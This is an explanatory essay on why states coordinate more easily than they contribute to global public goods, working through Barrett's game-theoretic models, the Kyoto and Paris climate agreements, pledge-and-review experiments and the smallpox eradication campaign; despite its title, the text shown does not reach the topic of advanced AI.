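# Why states coordinate more easily than they contribute to global public goods, and what this means for agreements on catastrophic risk and advanced AI

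## What coordination between states is, and how it differs from voluntary contribution and enforcement

States deal with cross-border problems mainly by negotiating treaties. Some treaties change what governments do, while others have little effect. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), the economist Scott Barrett of Columbia University attributed much of the difference to incentives. States do badly when an agreement requires them to give something up for the common benefit, and much better when each wants to do its part as long as enough others do theirs. Barrett used ideas from economics and game theory to develop the argument for environmental treaties, but governments face the same design problem with other global risks, including advanced AI.

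### Public goods, free riding and equilibrium

A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it, and without using it up. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks there, and one more walker doesn't reduce the light for the rest.

A global public good has the same two properties across all countries. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives clean air and the eradication of a disease as two of the purest cases. Once a disease is eradicated, nobody can catch it, including people in countries that spent nothing on the campaign. Barrett (2007), in a talk on the book, also listed deflecting asteroids, coordinating international time and slowing climate change. The number of countries that must act varies widely among these goods. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, whereas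 eradicating polio requires every country where the virus might survive, and slowing climate change requires most of the large emitters but not very small ones such as Monaco.

Anomaly thinks Barrett's book applies the term "global public good" too broadly by including the protection of human rights and a ban on therapeutic cloning. On Anomaly's account, the concept is appealing because it identifies results that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, so a ban that some governments regard as harmful does not qualify merely because many others want it.

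Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. A country that goes on burning coal while its neighbours pay to cut their emissions gets the same benefit to the climate as they do, and keeps the money. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, puts the temptation into a small model with n countries, where country i receives

$$u_i = aX - \tfrac{1}{2}(k_i + x_i)^2$$

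Here x_i is the country's own contribution, X is the sum of all countries' contributions, a is the value of each unit to every country, and k_i sets the cost of the country's first unit. Each further unit costs more than the last. A government that considers only its own interest contributes until the next unit costs it a, so it contributes a − k_i. But each unit is worth a to all n countries, so the contribution that would serve them best is na − k_i. With ten countries and k_i at zero, each contributes a tenth of what it should. The gap disappears when only the contributing country benefits, which is why a government can supply its own street lamps well but contribute too little to a stable climate.

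The last term is equilibrium, which means a set of choices where no participant would gain by changing only its own choice. Where everybody drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a fatal crash, so driving on the right is an equilibrium. Everybody driving on the left is another. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Harstad's ten countries are in equilibrium when each gives its tenth, because none of them would gain by giving more on its own.

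### Why states differ from citizens

Governments usually deal with free riding inside a country through taxes. When a majority in parliament votes to fund street lamps, even residents who would rather not pay have to. No one has that power over countries. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economist William Nordhaus traces this arrangement to the Treaty of Westphalia of 1648, which recognised a system of sovereign states. Under the international law that grew from it, even a very large majority of states cannot legally force a reluctant one to help pay for a global public good. Nordhaus (2015), in a presidential address to the American Economic Association, called this the "Westphalian dilemma".

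The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states concluded in 1969, sets out the rules of consent. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith (Article 26). It creates obligations for any other state only if that state accepts them expressly and in writing (Articles 34 and 35). Two-thirds of the states at a conference can adopt the text of a treaty, but the vote commits none of them to join. If a treaty is later amended, a party that does not accept the amendment stays bound by the original version. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

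States can also leave treaties. Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention* lets a party withdraw under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, the presumption is against a right to withdraw. In practice, Bradley and Gulati's *Withdrawing from International Custom* observes, nations often do have the right to withdraw from treaties unilaterally. It contrasts this with customary international law, the unwritten rules of conduct between states, from which the conventional view allows no unilateral exit. If the parties disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid, the convention provides for a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding.

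Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls participation in treaties voluntary in two senses. No state has to join, and a state that has joined might still not be forced to do what it promised. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a state, but no institution can compel it to act for the good of all. A state that finds its obligations too heavy can also give notice and withdraw, so penalties for breaking a treaty achieve little unless states are also worse off outside it.

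For this reason, economists look for self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, even with no higher authority to compel either. Harstad describes the difficulty as one of timing. When the other countries are about to keep their promises to contribute to an ordinary public good, a country's best response is to do what it would have done without the treaty. Keeping the promise must therefore still be in the country's interest after the negotiations are over.

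A long list of signatures is poor evidence that a treaty has stopped free riding. Barrett points out that even if every country concerned joins a treaty, each may still provide too little because the negotiators asked only for what everyone would accept.

### Two games with the same four numbers

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to pay for a measure against a shared danger. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

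| | Prisoners' dilemma: B acts | Prisoners' dilemma: B stays out | Coordination game: B acts | Coordination game: B stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A stays out** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoners' dilemma between states A and B, each can act or stay out. If B acts, A gets 3 by acting and 4 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets 1 by acting and 2 by staying out. Staying out is better by 1 in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to stay out and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both acted.

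If the 3 and the 4 are swapped, acting together becomes the best result for each country, and staying out while the other acts becomes the second best. Acting alone still brings 1, and joint inaction still brings 2. A now wants to act if B acts (4 against 3) and to stay out if B stays out (2 against 1). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both countries act and one in which neither does.

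Even two states with perfectly friendly preferences can get stuck in the second equilibrium, where both stay out. As the teaching site Game Theory 101's *Benevolent Cooperation* explains, a state that expects the other to be uncooperative wants to be uncooperative too, which justifies the other's behavior. How confident each state must be in the other before it acts depends on the payoffs. If A thinks that B will act with probability p, acting is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and staying out is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so acting is better when p is above one half. In the prisoners' dilemma, the same calculation makes staying out better by exactly 1 whatever p is, so A's trust in B doesn't affect its choice.

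The two games call for different treaties. In the coordination game, the treaty has to give each country good reason to expect the other to act. A promise from B may not be enough, because B would want A to act even if B secretly planned to stay out (B would get 3 rather than 2). Negotiators can address this doubt by having the treaty take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it, so that no country is left acting alone. The Vienna Convention, for example, required thirty-five ratifications. Once the treaty is in effect, each country does best by complying with it.

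In the prisoners' dilemma, the same clause doesn't remove the temptation to stay out, because B still prefers 4 to 3. A world government could remove it by fining a country 2 for staying out. The fine would turn the 4 into a 2 and the 2 into a 0, making acting the better choice whatever the other country does. Barrett points out that a third party able to enforce an agreement could sustain cooperation even in a dilemma played only once, but that no such third party exists between countries. Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can try to punish each other instead, though punishing usually hurts the punisher too.

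In a coordination game, each country wants to do more of something when others do more of it. A country's best choice can also depend on what others do in other kinds of games. Barrett gives the example of pollution that does more harm per unit the more of it there is. As other countries clean up, a further cut is worth less, so each country wants to do less.

The two-country table is also a simplification, and Barrett calls it "a gross error" to assume that only two countries play such dilemmas in a world of about 190. With many countries, a coordination game has a tipping point, the number of participants beyond which every country still outside is better off joining. Below that number, each reluctant country has good reason to stay out.

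### Barrett's thesis

Barrett claims in the 2016 paper that states generally struggle both to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements to cooperate, "but … they find it relatively easy to coordinate actions". Voluntary provision leaves the prisoners' dilemma unchanged and relies on each country accepting the payoff of 3 in the table when it could get 4. Enforcement uses penalties to try to lower the payoff of 4. Coordination is possible only when joint action already gives each country its best result, and it helps countries to reach that result together. In *The Paris Agreement*, a set of slides on climate negotiations, Barrett (2016) calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", and complains that negotiators have repeatedly treated climate change as a prisoners' dilemma while relying on voluntary contributions.

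The paper adds two qualifications. First, coordination may fall short of the ideal outcome, though Barrett holds that it nearly always works better than the alternatives. The measure that countries are willing to adopt together may be weaker than the one that would serve them best. Second, the need for coordination is evident in some cases, while in others it takes strategic thinking to find or create it. Smallpox eradication is close to an evident case, since each country gained from finishing the job if the others finished theirs. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the standard example of a case that took strategic thinking, because its negotiators restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and so changed how much countries gained by joining.

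Barrett supports the thesis with simple game-theoretic models and a handful of treaties. The models show that the logic holds under their assumptions, but not how often a real dilemma can be turned into a coordination game. The successful treaties may have worked partly because they addressed easier problems. The thesis also assumes that no dominant power is willing and able to coerce other states.

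This does not mean that most international problems are already easy. Sixteen years earlier, Barrett had disputed some scholars' reasoning that cooperation must not be very hard because many problems resemble coordination games. In his view, the problems that matter most for global public goods start out as dilemmas. The later advice to look for coordination is a response to that difficulty.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argues that sorting issues into dilemmas and coordination games misdescribes what leaders face. Because an arms, trade or environmental treaty can always be written in many ways, states must first bargain over which version to adopt, which resembles a coordination game, and then hold one another to it, which resembles a prisoners' dilemma. That seems right for most negotiations, but some agreements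 need a lot of enforcement and others need almost none. Once countries have settled on a common time standard, none of them gains much by breaking it, whereas a country that has agreed to deep emission cuts has a reason to cheat every year. Barrett's distinction still applies to the second stage, where it depends on whether a country would do better by dropping out once the terms are settled and the others are keeping to them.

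Where a country would otherwise stay out of an agreement, negotiators can try to change its decision with incentives. A pull incentive is a benefit for joining, such as money, technology or market access. A push incentive is a penalty for staying out, such as a ban on trade with members. Barrett calls these "carrots" and "sticks", and argues that sticks often need to be combined with carrots, because it is hardly fair to penalise a poor country for declining to pay for something it has little interest in protecting.

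## What to expect from voluntary pledges and from enforcement

Negotiators need to estimate what an agreement would achieve without incentives before they add any. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, Barrett makes that estimate with a prisoners' dilemma for any number of countries, simple enough to work through by hand.

### How many countries join

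Suppose that N countries are each deciding whether to act. Acting costs a country 1 and gives a benefit of b to every country, including the one that acts. If z countries act, country i receives

$$\pi_i = bz - q_i$$

where q_i is 1 if country i acts and 0 if it doesn't. The model assumes that b is below 1, so a country that acts alone pays more than it gets back. It also assumes that bN is above 1, so all the countries are better off when everyone acts than when nobody does. Without a treaty nobody acts, and each country gets 0.

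The treaty game has three stages. First, each country decides whether to join. Then the members decide together whether to act, choosing whatever benefits them most as a group. Finally, each outsider decides alone whether to act. A government thinking about joining has to foresee the later stages, so solving the game means working backwards from the last one.

Outsiders never act, whatever the others do, because they would give up 1 to gain b, and b is below 1. If there are k members, each gets bk − 1 when they all act and 0 when none does, so they act only if k is above 1/b. Let k* be the smallest whole number above 1/b. If a government sees k* − 1 others joining, it knows that its own signature will make the members act. Joining then brings it bk* − 1, which is a little above 0, so it joins. If k* others are already in, they will act anyway, and joining would again mean giving up 1 to gain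 b, so the government stays out and membership stops at k*.

With 20 countries and b at 0.15, 1/b is about 6.7, so 7 countries join. Each member gives up 1 and produces worldwide benefits of 3 (20 × 0.15), a net gain of 2, so the treaty is worth 14. If all 20 joined, it would be worth 40. If b rises to 0.35, each country's action does more good, but only 3 join, and the treaty is worth 18 out of a possible 120.

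| b | Countries that join | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total gain | Gain if all 20 acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 | 20 | 0.04 | no outsiders | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 18 | 120 |

When the possible gain is larger, countries fail to achieve 85 per cent of it, compared with 65 per cent when it is smaller. If each country's action brings a large benefit (a high b), a few members already gain by acting, so other countries have no reason to think the treaty depends on them. All 20 join only when b is so low that they would barely gain even with everyone in the treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derived the same pattern from slightly more general payoffs. Depending on the problem, full cooperation may fail with only three countries or hold with 200, but it holds with 200 only when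 there is little to gain.

Outsiders also do much better than members, so each country would rather be one of the 13 outsiders than one of the 7 members. We can't tell from the model which countries will join. If they decide in turn, the first 13 refuse and the last 7 have to join, which gives every government a reason to refuse early.

All of this assumes identical countries with a yes-or-no choice. Letting countries choose how much to contribute doesn't obviously help. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) notes that in a standard model with rising unit costs, at most three countries take part. Harstad does find larger coalitions once countries also invest in green technology, because staying out then becomes less attractive. If too few countries join, the members may prefer a short agreement, hoping for a bigger one later. Short agreements discourage investment, because a country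 that has already invested gets worse terms at the next negotiation.

### Why threats of punishment fail

Members can deter a country from leaving by threatening to stop acting if it does, but only if they would be better off carrying out the threat. In the example with b at 0.15, suppose that eight countries have joined and one wants to quit. The remaining seven would get 0.05 each by continuing and 0 by stopping, so they would continue, and the country that wants to leave knows it. In a treaty of seven, the same threat works. The remaining six would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver would lose the 0.05 it got as a member.

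Writing a harsher rule into the treaty doesn't change this. Negotiators could specify that the treaty takes effect only if all 20 countries ratify it. But if one country refused, the other 19 would have a strong incentive to sign a new treaty without it, because each could get 1.85 by doing so.

Governments deal with each other for decades, which can help them cooperate. But it is hard to believe that they would carry out a threat to end cooperation forever, because their diplomats can meet and agree to resume it. Results known as folk theorems show that any number of patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated dilemma. One way is a strategy called Grim, in which everyone acts until somebody fails to, and then nobody ever acts again. No country gains by departing from Grim on its own. After a single lapse, however, 20 countries following Grim would each get 0 in every later period,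 while they would each get 2 if they agreed to start again.

Barrett therefore counts a threat as credible only if the punishers would not all prefer to drop it. A milder strategy, Getting-Even, makes the offender act alone for as many periods as it cheated while the others withhold their own effort. The punishers then live off the offender's contribution and get b each, compared with bN − 1 if they forgive. They will see the punishment through only if

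$$b \geq bN - 1, \quad \text{or} \quad N \leq 1 + \tfrac{1}{b}$$

That allows full cooperation among up to 7 countries when b is 0.15 and up to 3 when b is 0.35, the same limits as when the game is played once. With 20 countries and b at 0.15, a country gets 0.15 from punishing and 2 from forgiving. Having only some members punish doesn't help in this model, because the members who keep acting lose from the punishment and would want to forgive.

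The result holds only if governments cannot commit themselves not to renegotiate. Barrett accepts that full cooperation would be possible if they could. Domestic law or concern for reputation may sometimes bind governments in this way, but negotiators would need some reason to count on it.

Scholars of treaties have disagreed about how much any of this matters, since states mostly keep the agreements they sign and treaties rarely use sanctions. Chayes and Chayes inferred that sanctions are unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid agreements that would ask much of them. Barrett answered that both sides had neglected participation. The three-stage game assumes that members always keep their word, yet only 7 of 20 states join. The worst a cheating member can do is act as it would outside the treaty, so a treaty that deters leaving also deters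 cheating.

Enforcement between states can work when members can withhold something from the offender alone. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled against them, and WTO rules allowed the European Union (EU) to retaliate. Less than a year before a presidential election, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The United States never considered leaving the WTO, because it would have lost access to lower trade barriers. No group of countries can withhold a stable climate from one country, though some treaties have used trade as leverage.

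### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Instead of enforcing contributions, an agreement can let each country set its own and rely on scrutiny by the others, as the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change does. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this approach with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played for real money in 39 groups of five.

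Each player received five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Each contributed chip of either colour paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it couldn't reduce the risk without contributing red ones.

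Past the 50-chip mark, a red chip was worth €0.45 to each player on average (the €0.05 payment plus 2 per cent of €20) and cost its owner €1. These payoffs fit the linear model with b = 0.45 and N = 5. Players would end with €14.50 each if they all kept their chips, counting a separate fund of €19 that they could not contribute, and with €24 each if they all contributed everything.

The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two rounds. The target and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see everyone else's choices. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. They did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end, depending on the version. Grades had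 no effect on earnings.

In all four versions, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. The reviews mostly changed targets and pledges. Players proposed an average target of about 79 chips without a review and about 92 when they expected grading before the contributions or at the very end, and pledges rose along with the targets. Contributions did not rise significantly when the grading came before or between the contribution rounds. They were 19 per cent higher with grading at the end than without a review, which reduced the average probability of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. But with ten groups in each of those versions, a difference of that size could fairly easily be chance (P = 0.112).

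Ambitious pledges were necessary for success but not sufficient. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips and so had a better than even chance of avoiding the disaster. These groups had pledged 91 chips on average. But the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had pledged about 75, which would have given them roughly an even chance if they had kept their pledges. In the first round, only one player across all eleven successful groups gave five chips or fewer, compared with an average of 1.66 players in each failed group. Other players noticed these low contributions and gave less in the second round.

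Experiments with somewhat different rules have had different results. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) had pairs of players pledge up to 12 units each, and each unit contributed returned 0.75 to both players. In the versions with a review, either player could then reject the pledges. The review raised joint earnings, and the improvement lasted through all twenty rounds in the version where a rejection left both players with their original 12 units. In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found no improvement from pledge and review or from letting groups begin with an easier task.

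The veto probably explains much of Lippert and Tremewan's result. If one player pledges 12 and the other pledges 0, the generous player would end with 9 and the partner with 21, so the generous player rejects the deal and keeps 12. The partner therefore can't profit from pledging nothing, and a generous pledge carries no risk. Countries reviewing each other's climate plans can complain, but none of them can stop a free rider from benefiting from everyone else's cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg's grades resemble that situation more closely.

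### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 legally bound industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average for the years 2008–12. Barrett concluded in 2008 that the protocol had not secured participation, compliance or substantial cuts, and that fixing one of these problems tended to make another worse.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which would have limited its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level, and by 2005 it was emitting 16 per cent more than in 1990. Canada ratified and accepted a 6 per cent cut, but by 2005 its emissions were 25 per cent above their starting level. Its government gave up on the target, and Canada left the protocol in 2012. Russia could join without cutting emissions, since its limit was its 1990 level and its emissions had already fallen 29 per cent below that. After the United States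 dropped out, Canada and Japan made their own ratification conditional on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and other sinks absorbed. The other members agreed, accepting a weaker treaty to secure the two countries' participation.

Many developing countries joined Kyoto because it required no emissions cuts from them. According to Barrett, global emissions would have kept rising even with full participation and perfect compliance. Nearly every country joined the parent treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and compliance was perfect, but the treaty didn't require anyone to reduce emissions.

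The Paris Agreement replaced binding limits with voluntary pledges and a collective goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Eleven years later, as in Magdeburg, the pledges fall short of the goal and the policies fall short of the pledges. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest estimates that the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century if countries carry out their pledges in full, and by 2.8°C under current policies. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 with the smallest possible overshoot would require emissions to fall 45 per cent from their 2025 level by 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15 per cent. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost the same as the year before.

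The United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. It only had to give a year's notice, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). It abandoned the Biden administration's pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. That was 70 per cent of the total increase among the 124 countries whose emissions went up. The Trump administration has also moved to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which no country has done before. OKDiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* gives 27 February 2027 as the date of that exit.

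The free-rider model doesn't fully explain the US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, because it treats each country as one actor with fixed interests and leaves out elections. The withdrawals do look like free riding, and the complaint that the agreement was unfair to American workers and businesses fits the model. But the United States has joined, left, rejoined and left again within about a decade, and the costs and benefits to it of a stable climate can't have changed that much in that time.

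Most other countries have carried on since the American exit, whereas in a treaty that only just benefits its members, one departure should make the rest stop. Only 60 of 193 parties met the September 2025 deadline for new pledges or had announced their targets by then, but 163 had submitted them by 9 November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a document from that month's COP31 climate conference. One likely reason is that many pledges contain little beyond what governments want to do anyway, so an American exit gives nobody a reason to withdraw them. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference ended without agreement on a proposed "pact".

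The same draft gives a much more favourable account of the Paris Agreement. Before the agreement, it reports, some projections put expected warming at more than 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their plans. The outlook has improved a lot, but how much of the improvement Paris caused is uncertain. As Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out when the agreement was new, nobody will ever observe the emissions that would have occurred without it.

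### Reasons to expect more cooperation

Players in the Magdeburg experiment gave between 46 and 60 per cent of the value of their chips, depending on the version, whereas the purely self-interested players assumed in the linear model would have given nothing. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. In Magdeburg, a player who expected one more chip from each of the others contributed about 0.77 of a chip more. For conditional cooperators the dilemma already resembles a coordination game, because they care more about matching what others give than about the money they would save by holding back. Some of this matching may be confusion about the rules. In most experiments, contributions also fall over repeated rounds as cooperators find that others give less than they had hoped.

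States have also tried conditional cooperation. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted one. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Five years later, European negotiators at Kyoto offered a 15 per cent cut on similar terms, and agreed to 8 per cent. Conditional offers work only if other governments also want to match them. Harstad suggests that reciprocity and altruism, although extremely important in daily life, are harder to observe in international policymaking. Two failed offers don't prove that, but they give little reason to expect governments to match each other's contributions as students do in laboratory experiments.

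The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave a different reason for optimism in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which documented communities that managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for long periods with rules they made and policed themselves. *Learning from regulatory failure* reports that 96 per cent of laboratory groups sharing a resource agreed on rules for conserving it, but only about a third set up penalties. Groups with penalties did better, with a median score of about 398 tokens against 358 for groups without them. Part of this difference may come from the kind of group that adopts penalties, since the groups chose for themselves whether to have them.

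Barrett doubts that Ostrom's cases apply to states, because the communities lived under governments that could intervene. One of Ostrom's first examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where national legislation had given the local cooperative its authority. A fishing village also has only tens or hundreds of users, who meet constantly and can often exclude an offender from the fishing ground. So although local groups can sometimes solve a dilemma without a distant authority, their success doesn't show that 190 sovereign states can.

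In *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), the political scientist Thomas Hale argues that the main obstacle to cutting emissions is getting reluctant countries started, and that free riding matters less. His reasons are that cutting emissions often brings private benefits along with the public one, that countries differ in how much they want to act, and that early action makes later action cheaper. If he is right, an agreement like Paris can be useful without penalties, by helping willing countries go first and returning to the others when their costs have fallen.

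Events since 2015 support part of this. Global renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, and solar power seven times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). A country that switches from coal to solar power because solar is cheaper does so without making a sacrifice for other countries.

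However, falling costs can reduce both a treaty's membership and the total gain from it. In the linear model, if acting costs c instead of 1, membership stops at the smallest whole number above c/b. With b at 0.15 and 20 countries, halving the cost to 0.5 cuts membership from 7 to 4, because fewer members are now enough to make acting worthwhile, and the total gain falls from 14 to 10. Every country acts only when the cost drops below 0.15, and then they act without a treaty. Hale's process may carry electricity generation past that point in most of the world, even though the United States burned more coal in 2025. It offers less hope for actions with no private return. Returning to 1.5°C also involves removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and storing it permanently, and a country that pays for its share of that gets little beyond the slight cooling that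 all countries share.

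## How to tell whether a problem needs only coordination

Before negotiating, governments can check whether a problem is as unpromising as carbon removal. They need to know how countries' efforts combine to produce the good, and what each country would do if the others acted and if they didn't.

### How countries' efforts combine

Barrett sorted global public goods into five classes in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

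| Class | What the result depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The country or group that does the most | Inventing a polio vaccine |
| Weakest link | The country that does the least | Eradicating a disease |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all countries' efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Mutual restraint | Countries holding back from something | Not testing nuclear weapons |
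| Common standard | Countries doing the same thing | Using English in air traffic control |

A common standard is the easiest of these to sustain, since an airport gains nothing by talking to foreign pilots in a language they don't know. A single best effort can also be easy. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed their polio vaccines in the United States with money from an American charity, the March of Dimes, and the whole world then used them. Barrett gives a rule for all-or-nothing goods in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If the good is worth more to one country than its full cost, somebody will probably supply it. If it is worth the cost only to several countries together, they have to pool their money, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN.

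Suppose a laboratory costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five countries. None of them would build it alone. But if four countries have each put in 2, the fifth gains by adding the last 2, because the laboratory won't be built without its share. Sharing the cost is then a coordination problem, even though the laboratory is a single best effort.

So a problem's class is only a first hint. A state that tests nuclear weapons just to keep up with its rivals would stop if they all stopped, but a state that wants a better arsenal regardless would keep testing and welcome their restraint. Even a weakest-link problem may need more than coordination. Barrett notes in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) that full cooperation is often an equilibrium in such problems but need not be.

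### Two questions for every country

Negotiators can ask whether a country would act if all the others did, and whether it would act if none did.

| | Would act if no other country did | Would not act if no other country did |
|---|---|---|
| **Would act if all the others did** | The country acts anyway | Coordination game |
| **Would not act if all the others did** | Chicken: someone should act, and each country would rather it were another | Prisoners' dilemma, if the world would gain from action |

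Countries that would act anyway don't need a treaty, and those in a coordination game need only assurance that the others will act. Game theorists call a situation "chicken" when a country would act if it had to but hopes another will act first.

If the world as a whole would not gain from action, countries are right to stay out. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) applies much the same reasoning to infectious diseases and includes this case. Some diseases are not worth eradicating, and governments do better to keep them at a tolerable level.

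The answers can change with the action negotiators propose, even for a single disease. When a country's neighbours vaccinate more people against measles, fewer infections cross its border, so it has less reason to vaccinate its own people. Rich countries that have already eliminated measles also gain little directly from paying for more vaccination in poor ones, so any money they give is essentially aid. But they would benefit directly from a successful campaign to eradicate the disease, because they could then stop vaccinating too.

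In a weakest-link problem, "all the others" means every other country, without exception. When the main global campaign against smallpox began in 1967, the disease was circulating continuously in 31 countries or territories. If each had had an independent 95 per cent chance of eliminating it, the chance that all 31 would succeed was only about one in five. A government might therefore want to do its part and still doubt that all the others will finish theirs.

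### The smallpox model

A country eliminates a disease when it immunises enough people for infections to die out within its borders. The world has eradicated the disease once every country has done this. How many people a country must immunise depends on how contagious the disease is. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, that number falls to (1 − p)R₀, and the disease dies out once it drops below 1. The critical share is therefore

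$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

R₀ is about 6 for polio, so a country needs to immunise about 83 per cent of its people. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which raises the required share above 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the vaccine always works and that people mix evenly, so campaigns may need to immunise a larger share, especially in crowded areas.

In the smallpox model of *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, each country chooses how much of its population to vaccinate. It gets β from the ordinary level of vaccination that suits it best. If it vaccinates up to the critical share while the disease persists elsewhere, it gets only α, which is less than β, because it pays for the extra vaccinations and has to keep them up to guard against infections from abroad. If every country reaches the critical share,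 each also gets a dividend D, because they can all stop vaccinating. The model assumes that

$$\alpha < \beta < \alpha + D$$

With α at 3, β at 5 and D at 6, for example, a country prefers ordinary control if the others haven't eliminated the disease, because it gets a payoff of 5 rather than 3. If they all have, it prefers to eliminate the disease too, for a payoff of 9 rather than 5. This is a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which every country gets 5 and another in which every country gets 9.

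The dividend from eradicating smallpox was large because even countries without the disease were vaccinating against it, and the vaccine killed a few of every million people who received it. Barrett argues that if eradication is feasible, holding a disease just short of it permanently never makes economic sense, since a little more vaccination would end the expense.

However, a small change to the numbers turns eradication into a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett's 2003 model includes the protection a country gets from vaccination abroad. Once all the others have eliminated the disease, the last country imports fewer cases, so ordinary control works better for it. Suppose its payoff from ordinary control rises from 5 to 10 as a result. Finishing eradication would give it only 9, so it doesn't finish. It gains 1 by stopping short, and each of the others loses a dividend of 6. Negotiators therefore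 need to look hardest at the country likely to finish last and what it would gain for itself by finishing.

### The campaign against smallpox

Industrialised countries had ended endemic smallpox at home by the 1950s, which shows that they were willing to act whatever the rest of the world did. But travellers kept bringing the disease back, so these countries went on vaccinating. In 1958 a Soviet delegate proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), and the assembly approved it unanimously the following year. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) recall in *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, that the assembly set aside no special funds and that most countries did little.

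The World Health Assembly voted in 1966 for an intensified programme costing $2.4 million a year, which began on 1 January 1967. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in the western and central African programme were free of it. Elsewhere the disease returned to countries that had got rid of it. It spread from South Africa to Botswana, and refugees brought it back to Bangladesh in 1972 after the war of independence. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia on 26 October 1977. In May 1980 the assembly endorsed the finding that smallpox was gone.

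The benefits of the smallpox eradication campaign far exceeded its cost. Foreign donors and the WHO spent about $98 million, and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent another $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The world saved about $1.35 billion a year in treatment, vaccination and lost lives, of which at least $1 billion went to developing countries. If those savings continue forever, their present value at a 3 per cent discount rate is $45 billion, or 459 times the international spending. Including the endemic countries' spending lowers the ratio to about 150. Barrett's 2003 paper put the ratio at 90.

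Eradicating smallpox was also a bargain for individual countries. The United States saved about $150 million a year by ending vaccination. India gained at least as much, mainly because its people no longer caught the disease, and elimination cost it only about $17 million extra. So governments had good reason to eliminate the disease if the others did.

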